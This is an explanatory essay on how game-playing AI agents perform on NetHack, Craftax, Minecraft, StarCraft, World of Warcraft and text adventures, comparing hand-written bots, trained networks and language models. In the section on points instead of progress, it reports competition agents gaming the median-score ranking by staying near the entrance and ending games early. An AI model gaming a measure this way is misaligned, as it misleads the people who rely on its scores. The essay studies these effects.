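No agent ascended, so the median score decided the ranking. Hand-written bots took the top three places. AutoAscend, the winner, had a median of about 5,300 points, nearly three times that of RAPH, the best entry with a neural network. When Hambro and colleagues compared each side's best single game, the bots scored five times as high. The neural entries still reached nearly five times the median of the 2020 networks.

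These results were poor by human standards. The NetHack wiki counts anyone who scores under 2,000 as a beginner, and Hambro and colleagues place AutoAscend just above that level. AutoAscend did much better with strong characters such as Valkyries, about one in 20 of which scored over 30,000.

### How AutoAscend plays

AutoAscend's code does two jobs. One part works out what is going on, and the other decides what to do about it.

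The first part reads the screen, including pop-up menus, and records everything the hero has come across, including levels the hero has left, the traps and shops on them, the age of each corpse, and the contents of the hero's bag. It also records conclusions the game never displays. Many items in NetHack have disguised names until the player identifies them, and AutoAscend uses the price a shopkeeper asks to narrow down what an item is. Once it has matched a disguise to an item, it rules that item out for every other disguise.

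The program makes decisions using hand-written strategies, each of which handles one kind of situation and usually takes many key presses. It can interrupt a strategy when something more urgent comes up. For example, if a monster appears while the hero is exploring a level, the combat strategy takes over, and if the hero is then badly hurt, emergency healing interrupts the combat.

In a fight, AutoAscend chooses from 34 actions. It can move, hit, shoot or zap a wand in any of eight directions (32 actions), wait, or write "Elbereth" on the floor, which scares off weaker monsters. It scores each action with a formula and picks the highest-scoring one. The programmers took the damage calculations from NetHack's code and the wiki. They also simplified the problem by having the bot always use its best available weapon.

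Food was a large part of the bot's success, especially with characters that are bad at fighting. Three rules cover it:

1. Eat fresh, safe corpses from the floor until the hero is full.
2. If there are none, and the hero is hungry, eat rations from the pack.
3. As a last resort, pray when the hero is fainting from hunger, but never within 500 turns of the last prayer.

A network that learns from points would find the third rule hard to discover. It would have to try praying when the hero is starving, then connect the hero's survival with that one key press among thousands. It would also have to learn that praying again too soon can anger the god, who may kill the hero. AutoAscend's programmers could look this up. More generally, Hambro and colleagues argue that people who wrote bots found it easy to add strategies such as finding Minetown, a town in one branch of the dungeon, whereas nobody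 had a reliable way to make networks discover such strategies or to give them the information in the wiki.

### How neural the neural entries were

The contest did not separate hand-written programs from trained networks as cleanly as its two prizes suggest. In RAPH, a trained network handled only the fighting, and hand-written rules did the rest. RAPH's programmers trained the network on the parts of each game with a hostile monster in view, joined together into one long series of fights. The network chose from 19 actions, which were moves, attacks and ready-made routines such as praying. Its inputs were features of the map and the monsters that the programmers had selected.

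AutoAscend's team wrote that they could improve their combat code most by replacing its formula with a more advanced method, such as a network trained on the same simplified actions. RAPH had done something close to that and scored about a third as much as AutoAscend. But the two programs differed in so many other ways that their scores are weak evidence of whether a network or a formula fights better. Much of the threefold gap may come from differences in their hand-written rules.

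The company Kakao Brain came second in the neural track with a network that learned to play entirely by trial and error, but its team still used their knowledge of NetHack. They split the actions into choices of command, direction, item and spell, since the same key can mean different things at different moments. They also trained separate networks for five difficult roles and gave each its own extra reward, such as one for killing monsters with spells as a Wizard. Each network was trained for 10 billion steps.

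#### When the picture was the better input

Another neural team, Chaotic Dwarven GPT-5 (the name is older than OpenAI's model), started from raw observations. It had software draw the game's characters as a colour image, much like the part of the terminal a human player would look at, instead of giving the network NetHack's internal codes. The network also received the game's messages and the hero's statistics. After less than 24 hours of training on one graphics card, the agent reached a mean score of about 700, compared with about 400 for the organisers' baseline, which used the codes.

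The image leaves out information that the codes contain, such as which kind of cat the letter f stands for. But networks designed for images train quickly and soon learn that certain colours and shapes go together. Küttler and colleagues note that the codes are not ideal for machine learning, since more than half of them describe the view from inside a monster that has swallowed the hero.

The comparison was not controlled, because the new agent also used faster training software and a different learning method. Kakao Brain's team, by contrast, expected game-specific information to work better than an image, and finished one place higher, though with far more computing power. The comparison still shows that a symbolic interface doesn't guarantee an advantage. Symbolic codes help most when their meanings are already built into the program, as they were in AutoAscend.

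### Teaching a network to copy the winner

If networks failed because they couldn't discover good strategies, they might do better by imitating a program that had them. *NetHack is Hard to Hack*, by Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, tested this on a large scale. Its opening gives the bots' lead in 2021 as over fourfold instead of nearly threefold, probably because it compares them only with purely neural agents, which excludes the hybrid RAPH.

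Piterbarg and colleagues proposed three reasons for the gap:

- The bots choose a strategy first and a key press second, and most networks choose only key presses.
- Hand-written code reads the many parts of the screen better than a small network does.
- The bots have ways to recover from their own mistakes.

To test them, they modified AutoAscend to record which of its 11 main strategies produced each key press. They then had it play about 110,000 games, which yielded more than three billion examples. The simplest network learned to predict AutoAscend's next key press from the screen. A hierarchical version first predicted the strategy, and then a part of the network devoted to that strategy chose the key.

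The table gives mean scores in 1,024 unseen games. The recurrent network keeps a running summary of the whole game, and the transformer version adds the kind of network that language models use. "Practice" means that the network also played the game itself and learned from its score.

| Training | Network | Predicts keys only | Predicts strategy first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Recurrent | 658 | 931 |
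| Imitation | With transformer | 1,318 | 1,151 |
| Imitation and practice | Recurrent | 1,204 | 1,551 |
| Imitation and practice | With transformer | 1,326 | 1,346 |

Each proposed remedy helped in some cases. Predicting the strategy raised the recurrent network's score by about 40%, but enlarging the part of the network that chose the key did not, so the benefit came from the strategies. The strategy labels hurt the transformer version when it only imitated, which Piterbarg and colleagues attribute to overfitting, meaning it fitted the training games too closely to do well in new ones. Practice helped the weaker networks most. The best combination still reached only 18% of AutoAscend's average score of 8,556, closing about a ninth of the gap between the simplest network and AutoAscend.

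More training data did not seem to solve the problem either. Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks on between 10 and 100,000 games, and scores levelled off at around 1,000 games. A network with twice as many parameters scored lower. The researchers concluded that scale alone would not be enough.

That conclusion is stronger than the experiment allows, since every network trained for only 48 hours on a single graphics card. Piterbarg and colleagues say that scores had stopped rising within this budget, but we can infer little from that about budgets a thousand times larger. The experiment is better evidence of how much of AutoAscend's skill shows in its key presses. The recordings contained the screen, the key and the name of the strategy, but not the bot's record of the dungeon, such as the age of a corpse or the turn of the last prayer. A network that copies AutoAscend has to reconstruct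 this record from earlier screens, and the networks may have failed mostly at that. Piterbarg and colleagues did not test this directly, but their results also suggest it. The transformer's score fell sharply when they removed the recurrent part, which holds the long-term memory.

The strategy labels were also hand-coded knowledge. AutoAscend's programmers had divided NetHack into fighting, eating, exploring and so on, and the hierarchical networks reused that division.

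### Points instead of progress

Ranking by median score changed how the entrants' programs played. A median doesn't depend on how high the best scores are, so a team gained little from making a strong Valkyrie stronger and a lot from keeping its Tourists alive. Hambro and colleagues found agents that stayed on the first level on purpose, where weak heroes are safer. Many of these heroes starved, because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. Other agents ended games early once they had enough points, to save time for the remaining games. RAPH shows signs of both behaviors.

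An agent has to descend through the dungeon to win, but its score is a poor measure of how deep it gets. In the first experiments with the environment, Küttler's networks played as a Monk and averaged 748 points and dungeon level 5.4. In Piterbarg and colleagues' tests, AutoAscend scored more than ten times as much but reached only level 3.1 on average. AutoAscend played every role and the Monk is an easy one, which explains some of the difference in depth. AutoAscend's best Valkyries also passed 30,000 points while still far from the end of the game.

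The choice of measure probably did not decide which side won. AutoAscend also went deeper and survived longer than the networks that Piterbarg and colleagues trained, which reached an average depth between level 1.1 and 1.4. But the measure did reward all the entrants for careful play near the entrance, which a programmer can write rules for in a few months. A measure based on milestones, which Hambro and colleagues suggest for future competitions, would have been harder for the bots too.

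### Older bots

Hand-written players for roguelikes are much older than neural ones. Rog-O-Matic, from the early 1980s, plays Rogue, the game that gave the genre its name. In May 2026, rogue-bench, a benchmark of language models on Rogue, compared Rog-O-Matic with five small models on its *Leaderboard*. Each player played five ten-minute games in the same dungeon, trying to collect as much gold as possible.

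| Player | Best score | Median score | Median key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rog-O-Matic | 923 | 465 | 3,422 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23 | 0 | 172 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 5 | 129 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 364 |

Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.6 also had a best score of 5. The time limit contributed to these results. Claude Haiku 4.5 ran out of time in all five games, while Rog-O-Matic pressed thousands of keys in a minute or two. Most of the models also played badly. Four of GPT-5.4-mini's five games ended because the hero had stood in the same place for 50 turns. The benchmark's creators call it experimental and had tested only small models with a simple harness, so the results don't measure the strongest models of 2026. They do show how far a few decades-old rules can get when the programmers who wrote them understood the game well, although Rog-O-Matic never found the Amulet needed to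 win Rogue.

BotHack, a 2014 bot, gained much of its strength in NetHack from an exploit. Hitting a black pudding with an iron weapon can split it into two monsters, each of which gives experience and may leave an item behind when killed. BotHack farmed puddings in large numbers until its hero was strong enough to make the late game considerably easier. Pudding farming was a legitimate discovery about the game, but a human player had made and published it, and the bot could no longer benefit from it once NetHack's developers changed the rules. A person would have noticed that the method had stopped working and tried something else.

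### A learner that started with nothing

The 2021 result raises the question of whether a network can learn such a game without any of this help. The closest test so far uses Craftax (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, *Craftax*, 2024), a simpler roguelike that combines elements of the survival game Crafter and of NetHack. The player gathers materials, makes tools and armour, and descends through nine randomly generated floors to a final battle. Potion effects change from game to game, so the player has to test the potions again each time. The game runs on a graphics card, fast enough for a billion steps of practice in about an hour.

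*The Craftax Benchmark* (Matthews and colleagues) reports that when the game was released, no learning method had reached a single achievement in the two hardest of its four classes of achievement after a billion steps. By September 2026, an agent described in *Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) had reached 71% of the maximum return after 20 billion steps. It makes armour, learns to cast fireballs and fights its way down to the fire realm on level 6. It started with no prior knowledge and was trained using PPO, with a recurrent network for memory.

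Cornelisse gives the agent's learning method, size and amount of practice, but not whether it sees pixels or symbols. Symbols are more likely, because Craftax offers both but its official benchmarks use only the symbolic version, a list of 8,268 numbers encoding what is on each square and what the hero is carrying. Matthews and colleagues argue that images would add the separate problem of learning to see to a game meant to test exploration and memory, and would make it run about ten times slower. If the agent did use symbols, it had to learn what the numbers meant but not how to recognize a zombie in a picture.

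The reward also helped the agent. Craftax rewards the player for each of 65 achievements the first time they happen in a game (Cornelisse counts 67), and many of these are steps towards others. When Cornelisse let an untrained network play 1,000 games, it unlocked only 14 achievements by accident, such as waking up or making a wooden pickaxe, and entered the dungeon in about 0.4% of games. Each achievement brings the next within the learner's reach. Matthews and colleagues had first given the same reward for every achievement, but agents learned to avoid the dungeon because they usually died there. They fixed this by giving up to eight times as much reward for the hard achievements. NetHack's scoring has no similar sequence of steps. So the agent learned to play from its own experience, but people who knew the game had chosen what to reward.

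The practice also ran to 20 billion steps, which would take a person playing at the speed of Matthews and colleagues more than 120 years without a break. One of them, who knew the rules thoroughly, completed every achievement for the first time after about five hours.

This result makes it less likely that the networks lost in 2021 because of something networks cannot learn. A single network with no list of strategies learned a long chain of dependent steps, although in an easier game than NetHack and with a better reward. Enough practice may partly replace the hierarchy that Piterbarg and colleagues found missing.

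AutoAscend's win in 2021 therefore mostly reflected how much a few people who knew NetHack well could write down during a 144-day competition, and how badly the learning methods of the time handled decisions whose consequences come thousands of moves later. In Chollet's terms, nearly all of the bot's skill came from priors, since it would have played its first game exactly as well as its last. The result doesn't show which kind of program would learn a new roguelike faster, and AutoAscend could not have learned one at all.

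## What changes when the agent chooses ready-made actions instead of single key presses?

AutoAscend's programmers wrote routines for fighting, eating and exploring, as well as the rules for choosing among them. Researchers can instead write only the routines and let a language model choose which one to use next.

Reinforcement learning researchers call such a routine an option, a term that Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh introduced in 1999. An option, or skill, has three parts. In NetHack, a skill for going down the stairs could have these:

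- The starting condition is the set of situations in which the agent may call the skill. Here, the hero must have seen a staircase.
- The inner policy picks each key press while the skill runs. It moves the hero one square at a time along the shortest known path, then presses the key for going down.
- The stopping rule gives control back to the agent, either because the hero has arrived on the next level or because something unexpected has happened, such as a monster coming into view.

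Deciding in these longer units is called temporal abstraction, and simple arithmetic shows why it could help. Suppose the hero needs 200 key presses to find the stairs, the agent gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and one wrong decision ruins the attempt. If each skill covers 20 key presses, the chances of success are:

```
200 key presses:  0.99^200 ≈ 0.13
 10 skill calls:  0.99^10  ≈ 0.90
```

The second figure is correct only if the skills themselves never fail. Because each call saves the agent 19 decisions, the advantage would disappear only if each skill failed about 17% of the time (1 − 0.99^19). The example also exaggerates the danger of single key presses, since most wrong steps in a real game do no lasting harm.

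### A library of 78 skills

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* tests how much ready-made skills help language models play NetHack. Its library, CodeHack, contains 78 skills written in Python, ranging from putting on a helmet to exploring a level. A model may call any of them at any time. A skill that can't do anything ends at once and returns a message to the model. A running skill stops early if the hero loses health or a hostile monster comes within reach.

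The researchers tested 14 models on three versions of the game: one with only primitive actions, one with only skills, and one with both. Everything else stayed the same, including the English description and character map that the models received each turn. The hero was always a human Valkyrie, and games lasted at most 5,000 steps.

The main measure, progression, is based on records of human games. The researchers took the deepest dungeon level and the highest experience level that the hero reached, and for each estimated the chance that a human player who got that far would win. Progression is the larger of the two estimates.

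| Average of 14 models | Primitive actions | Both | Skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Score | 84 | 291 | 318 |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

With primitive actions, most models hardly left the first level. GPT-5, the strongest of the 14 models, reached dungeon level 4 in 84% of its games with skills and in 3% without them. With skills, it reached level 8 in a quarter of its games, still far from the bottom of the dungeon.

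Ready-made actions reduce the cost mostly because the agent calls the model about a fifth as many times per game. GPT-5 accounts for most of the average cost, and its cost per game fell from $50.41 to $6.44. Without GPT-5, the average falls by nearly the same proportion, from about $0.80 to $0.14.

GPT-5 also played seven small tasks in MiniHack, where skills raised its success rate by 55 percentage points on average. In a task where the hero has to find a wand of death and use it on a minotaur, its success rate rose from 28% to 97%. In the hardest task, which combines a maze, a lava river and a minotaur, it rose from 0% to 25%. The programmers had added seven skills for lava and levitation for MiniHack, including one called "cross_lava_river", so part of the gain in the lava tasks comes from the programmers' knowledge of the test.

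### Whose ability is it?

Each model was the same in all three versions, so the gain comes from the code that people wrote. In Chollet's terms, the skills add to the priors. Even the skills' names give the model knowledge of the game. A model that reads "dip_for_excalibur", one of the 78 names, learns that dipping a sword into something might produce a famous weapon, which NetHack players had to discover or look up.

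The set-up may also have favoured skills because models could see only their last five turns. Five turns may cover five steps across a room for an agent using primitive actions, but the exploration of half a level for an agent using skills. Both got a summary of the map, but a longer history might have narrowed the gap.

Choosing among skills still takes judgement, as the results for individual NetHack models show. With primitive actions, all 14 models reached an average depth between 1.00 and 1.59, so their scores barely differed. With skills, Gemma3-4B, the weakest, reached 1.19 and GPT-5 reached 5.73. The skills removed an obstacle that had stopped almost every model before its strategy could matter. The exact list of objects instead narrowed the differences between the Atari models, because it removed the task at which they differed.

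The programmers don't deserve all the credit for GPT-5's score with skills, but it would be wrong to compare that score with another model's score without skills. The library may also suit GPT-5 particularly well, because the programmers used GPT-5's practice games to find and fix faults in the skills.

### Situations without a skill

No skill library covers everything in NetHack. The researchers removed one group of skills at a time and had Gemma-4-31B play 64 games with each reduced library. Performance fell most without the skills for exploring and moving around, including those for stairs. It generally fell less when models could also use primitive actions, because they could still walk to the stairs one key press at a time.

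In one of GPT-5's games, the hero was in a vault, a closed room full of gold, and a guard demanded that the hero drop the gold before leaving. CodeHack has no skill for dropping gold, so a model with only the skills would have had no direct way to obey. GPT-5 called "explore", which did nothing, and the guard repeated the demand. GPT-5 then used primitive actions to drop all 650 gold pieces and follow the guard's corridor, and went back to exploring with skills.

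On average, though, having both skills and single key presses was slightly worse than having skills alone, and it cost more than twice as much. The model has to decide what to do and also whether to use a skill or key presses to do it. Before GPT-5 dropped the gold, it opened and cancelled unrelated menus and walked north and back.

### Practice with and without skills

The researchers also trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3.5-4B, on NetHack by trial and error, with the game's score as the reward. The table gives the average depth the two models reached.

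| Actions | Depth before training | Depth after training |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Both | 1.6 | 4.9 |
| Skills | 2.5 | 5.2 |

Training widened the gap. The gain in depth was 7.2 times as large with skills as with primitive actions, and 8.6 times as large with both. But the training budget was measured in model decisions, and one skill call can cover many key presses, so the models with skills probably played through much more of the game. The comparison therefore shows that skills lead to more improvement for the same number of decisions, but not that the models learned more from the same amount of play.

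Training partly made up for the missing skills. After training, Qwen with primitive actions scored 335, more than the untrained Qwen with skills (216). It still didn't go as deep, which fits the tendency of NetHack agents to collect points near the entrance. In MiniHack, training raised Llama's success rate from 12% to 25% with primitive actions, compared with a rise from 57% to 62% with skills.

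### Minecraft through a programming library

Minecraft is a game about digging and building in a randomly generated world of blocks. The closest thing to winning is defeating the Ender Dragon, which requires a long chain of preparations. For example, players need iron tools to mine diamonds and must later cross a dangerous second world called the Nether.

Some research agents play from the screen with a keyboard and mouse. Video PreTraining, a 2022 OpenAI model, learned to do this from online videos and could make diamond tools. According to Scientific American, DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds by trial and error, using a learned model of the game to predict the results of its actions. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap report in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* that DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, was the first agent to obtain diamonds purely from recorded play. All three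 agents needed large amounts of play or recordings, and diamonds are only an early stage on the way to the dragon.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) that a team of four agents had beaten the game. Each was an ordinary Gemini coding agent that controlled one player through Mineflayer, an open-source library for writing Minecraft bots. Mineflayer lets a program read the player's surroundings and order basic actions such as digging a block, crafting an item or attacking. A plugin finds walking routes. The agents never saw the screen. They wrote short programs, for instance to walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, and read the text that came back.

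The team won after 27 hours and 14 minutes, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths. The instructions contained no game strategy, and nobody wrote skills for the agents, so they built their own. Nineteen minutes into the game, one agent warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting, and all four agents later included a helper function with the fix in their programs, 655 in total. Another function stopped leftover code from programs that had run out of time. Eyes of Ender fly towards the underground portal that leads to the dragon, so one agent threw two, measured their directions and calculated where the lines crossed, which gave a location 43 metres off.

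These agents worked one level below CodeHack's users, because people supplied the basic actions and the agents had to turn them into skills. GPT-6 Astra did something similar when it wrote helper code for its NetHack win. The AI Bengineering project gave a single Claude Opus 5 agent 37 high-level tools made for Minecraft, and the agent defeated the dragon in September 2026. It had more help than DeepMind's four agents but played on Normal difficulty rather than Easy, so it is hard to say which run was more impressive.

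Faldor and colleagues acknowledge that their result comes from a single run and that Gemini already knew a great deal about Minecraft and Mineflayer. Mineflayer also provides information that a human player can't see, including blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state.

### Tools that see through rock

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a typical Minecraft tool for mining a block searches all the terrain the game has loaded, including blocks hidden behind rock, then picks a matching block and walks to it. An agent that asks for diamond ore may get a diamond it never saw, because the tool did the searching.

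One experiment ran the same models in the same worlds with two kinds of tools. One kind could use everything the game had loaded, as standard tools do, while the other could use only what was in the player's line of sight or what the player had touched. The player had an hour of game time to get as far as possible towards the portal to the dragon.

Three mid-sized models found a diamond in 76% to 94% of games with the standard tools, but in only 32% to 40% with limited tools. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, found one in 72% of games with the limited tools. Its average score with those tools, 154 out of 300, was lower than the score of every mid-sized model with the standard tools (169 to 178). Anyone who compared published scores without checking the tools could have concluded that the mid-sized models were better.

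The other experiments show that searching accounts for most of the difference:

- Yi and colleagues cut the game into stages and had DeepSeek v4.1 Flash play each one separately. In stages where it didn't have to find anything hidden, such as making tools from wood, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts with the limited tools and 149 of 150 with the standard ones. In stages with a hidden target, it succeeded in 41 and 125.
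- When the model itself received only visible information but its tools could still use hidden blocks, DeepSeek recovered 70% of the difference between the two conditions, and GLM 5.3 Flash recovered 98%. Restricting what a model is told is therefore not enough if its skills can look elsewhere.
- People using the limited tools found a diamond in 22 of 30 attempts at that stage, compared with 11 of 30 for DeepSeek. So the task was possible without hidden information, and the model was worse at searching.

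The standard tools raised the score of Qwen 3.5 9B, a weak model, by only 10 points, compared with 32 to 44 points for the other models. This is because knowing where the iron is doesn't help a model that can't make the pickaxe needed to mine it.

The victory in DeepMind's run is good evidence that the agents could plan, write code and work together for more than a day. It is much weaker evidence that they could search an unknown world, which is a large part of what a person does in Minecraft.

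### Limits meant to make a match fair

Two of the best-known game-playing programs of 2019 already read the game's data directly, and their developers added limits to make matches against people fairer.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a strategy game in which each player commands an army in real time. Instead of an image, it received a list of units with their types, positions and health. The first version could see the whole visible map at once, while people have to move a camera to look closely at one place at a time. It beat two professionals, TLO and MaNa, five games to none each. DeepMind then trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in a live game in January 2019. That version had trained for only about a week, so we can't tell from the loss how much the camera mattered. The final version also used a camera and could make at most 22 different actions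 in any five seconds. It ranked above 99.8% of active players on the game's official server.

OpenAI Five, the Dota 2 program, had some ready-made actions that its opponents lacked, because hand-written scripts bought its items. It received about 16,000 numbers per observation and had no camera. It chose an action 7.5 times a second, and OpenAI lengthened its reaction time from 80 to 200 milliseconds to bring it closer to a person's. It played with only 17 of the game's more than 100 heroes.

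These limits address speed better than perception. An agent that gets the exact health of every unit as a number never misreads the screen in a crowded fight, even if it has to act slowly. On the other hand, both programs mostly gave orders like those people give with a mouse click, such as sending a unit to a place. The game then finds the route for people and programs alike. A walk that takes 20 key presses in NetHack takes one click in StarCraft, so what counts as a primitive action depends partly on the game.

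In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra finished the starting area for orcs in World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game, in 40 minutes without dying (Downing, 2026, *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'*). It read the data that the game's server sends over the network instead of seeing the screen, and it built much of the interface itself. *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* (林, 2026) reports that the model wrote a module that interprets 28 types of server message. When it found that it had no way to plan routes, it wrote a program for that too, using the server's own navigation files.

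The area is meant for beginners, and the game ran on a private server whose files the model could read. The result is therefore better evidence of Astra's programming ability than of its playing ability. Its route-finding program led it through a few walls that the server's files marked as passable. The files also listed who gives each quest and where the enemies appear. *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村* (克雷西, 2026) reports that the project's developer compared this to a person spending hours on Wowhead, a website of World of Warcraft guides, except that Astra read the database directly.

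## What does a language model gain from having read about the game?

When GPT-6 Astra looked up World of Warcraft quests in the server's files, its developer knew which files the model had. It is much harder to find out what a language model had read before it started playing.

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. This stage isn't designed for any particular game, but the text includes what people have written about games, which for a popular game can mean wikis, strategy guides, forum discussions and the source code. A model can therefore learn facts that apply to only one game, such as that a floating eye can paralyse the hero in NetHack, along with facts that help in hundreds of games, such as that keys open doors. Both are priors in Chollet's formula, but only the knowledge about keys would help with a game nobody has written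 about.

Much of this knowledge probably comes from the NetHack wiki, which AutoAscend's programmers also consulted when writing its rules. The programmers decided how the bot should use each fact, for example exactly when it should pray. A language model trained on the same advice still has to recall it at the right moment, work out when the hero last prayed and press the right keys.

Researchers call a benchmark contaminated if its answers appear in a model's training data. An exam question with a published answer is a clear case. Games with randomly generated levels are a less clear case, because guides can explain the rules and good strategies but can't give the layout of a new level or the moves to make in it.

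Reading about a game helped agents long before today's language models. In 2011, S. R. K. Branavan, David Silver and Regina Barzilay built an agent for the strategy game Civilization II that searched the official manual for sentences that seemed relevant to its situation. It learned which sentences were useful only from the results of its games, and it beat the built-in opponent more often than a version without the manual. In 2023, another group gave GPT-4 the paper that introduced the survival game Crafter, and the model outscored agents that had learned by practising for a million steps.

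In the Civilization study, the researchers could measure the value of reading by taking the manual away. It is hard to remove what a trained language model learned from the NetHack wiki, so researchers have to estimate the wiki's contribution indirectly.

### BALROG

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on six existing games and game-like environments without training the models to play them.

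| Environment | What the player does | Score from 0 to 100 | Time a person needs to master it |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI | Follows instructions such as "go to the blue ball" | Solved or not | Seconds |
| TextWorld | Explores and cooks by typing commands | Subtasks completed | Minutes |
| Crafter | Gathers materials, makes tools and survives | Milestones reached | Hours |
| Baba Is AI | Changes the rules of a puzzle by pushing word blocks | Solved or not | Hours |
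| MiniHack | Completes small NetHack tasks | Solved or not | Hours |
| NetHack | Plays the full game | Progression | Years |

The models received the rules, a list of actions with short explanations, an English description of the current situation and a history of 16 observations. In MiniHack and NetHack they also received a map drawn in text characters. If a model output an impossible action, the software reported the error and carried out a default action instead.

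Paglieri and colleagues devised the progression measure because they thought NetHack's points don't adequately reflect progress. According to *BALROG*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the measure depends on the deepest dungeon level the hero reaches, from 1 to 50, and the highest experience level, from 1 to 30. The tests of the CodeHack skill library used a measure of the same type.

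The best models of 2024 were mediocre overall and very poor at NetHack. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 32.6% across the six environments, GPT-4o 32.3% and Llama 3.1 70B 27.9%. OpenAI's o1-preview did best in NetHack, with an average progression of 1.5%. No model solved the two hardest MiniHack tasks. The averages also partly reflect factors other than playing ability. For example, the Gemini models scored zero in TextWorld because Google's software wrongly flagged the prompts as unsafe.

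Paglieri and colleagues also ran every environment except TextWorld with an image of the current situation added to the text. GPT-4o and Llama 3.2 did worse with the image, while Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about equally well either way. The paper's introduction overstates this result by concluding that models with vision perform "much worse" when they also get an image, since only some of them did. The results also differ from the later Atari tests, where models scored best when given both the picture and an exact list of objects. One possible reason is that BALROG's text already described the surroundings, so the image had little to add. The models are two years old, so the result is weak evidence about how well current models use images.

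Most of these environments generate their levels randomly, and Paglieri and colleagues argue that simple memorisation therefore won't solve the benchmark. They are right about layouts, but a model can still use what it has read about the rules, and the 2024 models had evidently read a good deal about NetHack.

### Knowing that the food is rotten

When Paglieri and colleagues asked GPT-4o about eating rotten food in NetHack, it correctly answered that this is very dangerous, but when it played, it often ate rotten food and died. The models they tested could also answer questions about the game's mechanics and best strategies but failed to apply the answers. Paglieri and colleagues call this a "knowing-doing gap".

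One likely reason is that the question mentions the danger, whereas NetHack doesn't display a corpse's age. The player has to remember when the monster died. AutoAscend records this for every corpse it has seen. If a language model sees only its last 16 observations, the kill may no longer be among them, and then its knowledge about rotten food gives it no reason to avoid that corpse.

A short history can't be the whole explanation, though. Hugging Face's *TextQuests* (2025) describes a benchmark of 25 text adventures that Infocom made in the 1980s. The player reads descriptions of places and types commands. A game can take a person more than 30 hours and require hundreds of exact actions. At every step, models got their entire history, which could exceed 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). They still made mistakes about their own past, such as counting an item as picked up when it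 wasn't. In Zork I, a model dropped a matchbook in one room and later recalled leaving it in another.

Navigation was especially hard. In Wishbringer, the player climbs a cliff and later has to come down by reversing the same directions. Most models couldn't get down, even though the directions were in their history. All the leading models of the time also struggled with a famous maze in Zork I. Players have shared maps of that maze for decades, so the models had probably read something about it, but they still couldn't keep track of where they were. As the history grew, models also became more likely to repeat earlier actions than to make a new plan.

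Each model played every game twice, once with Infocom's official hints and once without, for up to 500 steps. Comparing the two runs directly measures how much the hints help, because the model and the game are the same in both. But the model still has prior knowledge in the run without hints, because these games are about 40 years old and complete solutions are easy to find online. If the hints make little difference, the model may already have known the solution or may have been unable to use the hints. Researchers could distinguish these two cases by first asking the model about the solution, as Paglieri and colleagues did with rotten food.

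### The first NetHack win by a language model

Kenny tried twice to close this gap in NetHack. In a January 30, 2026 post on the personal blog *Vaguely Aligned*, Kenny described building a harness for the game by hand. All the models Kenny tried struggled. Kenny was convinced that a model would need a carefully crafted interface to win. Kenny had never won either, and ended the post wondering whether a model would do so first.

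GPT-6 Astra won the game in September after 37,140 turns, playing version 3.6.7 on Hardfought, a public server. It had come close to winning on its first attempt. This time Kenny left the harness to the model and didn't read the code.

Most of the help the model had, including the helper code and memory files, made it easier to act on what it knew. The terminal was shown with some added structure, which made the screen easier to read. When the model sent several key presses at once, the harness had a way to keep it from continuing blindly if something changed.

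Only the reference material added facts. The source code is the most exact description of the rules and is more reliable than a model's memory of a wiki. But it doesn't contain the layout of a particular dungeon, so the model still had to explore and survive its own mistakes.

Kenny says the reason for choosing NetHack was that "knowing what to do and actually doing it are very different things". A model may explain an interaction with a monster perfectly and then fail to apply the explanation. The January models had also read about NetHack, so reading alone can't account for the September win. Both the model and the harness had changed by then, and Kenny doesn't separate their effects. The win does undermine Kenny's earlier belief that a person had to design the harness.

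The result is hard to compare with BALROG, whose standard set-up provides no notes, helper code or reference books. A BALROG progression score mostly reflects what a model can do with its own knowledge and a short memory, whereas the winning run shows what a much newer model could do with a lot of support, most of which it had built itself.

### A sequel that models have read less about

Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark tests models on Slay the Spire, the roguelike card game that Amber Eye learned from play alone. The models have to click on the right things on the screen and play for long stretches without help. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the hardest difficulty, GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs, GPT-6.1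 Sol won 20%, and the other models won almost none.

Slay the Spire is nearly ten years old, and players have written about its cards and strategies in great detail. To check how much the models relied on this, Mantell and Stewart also tested them on Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting. They conclude that the scores on the original game didn't come solely from prior knowledge.

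This is a reasonable conclusion, but the test can't show how much reading helped. The sequel's hardest setting is easier than the original's, so we would expect a higher win rate even if Astra played worse. One way to adjust for this is to compare Astra with the best human players, who win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Astra won a fifth as often as they did in the original and more than a third as often in the sequel, which suggests that knowing less didn't hurt it. The comparison looks different for losses, which fell by two thirds for top players (from 15% to 5%) but only by about a fifth for Astra (from 83% to 65%).

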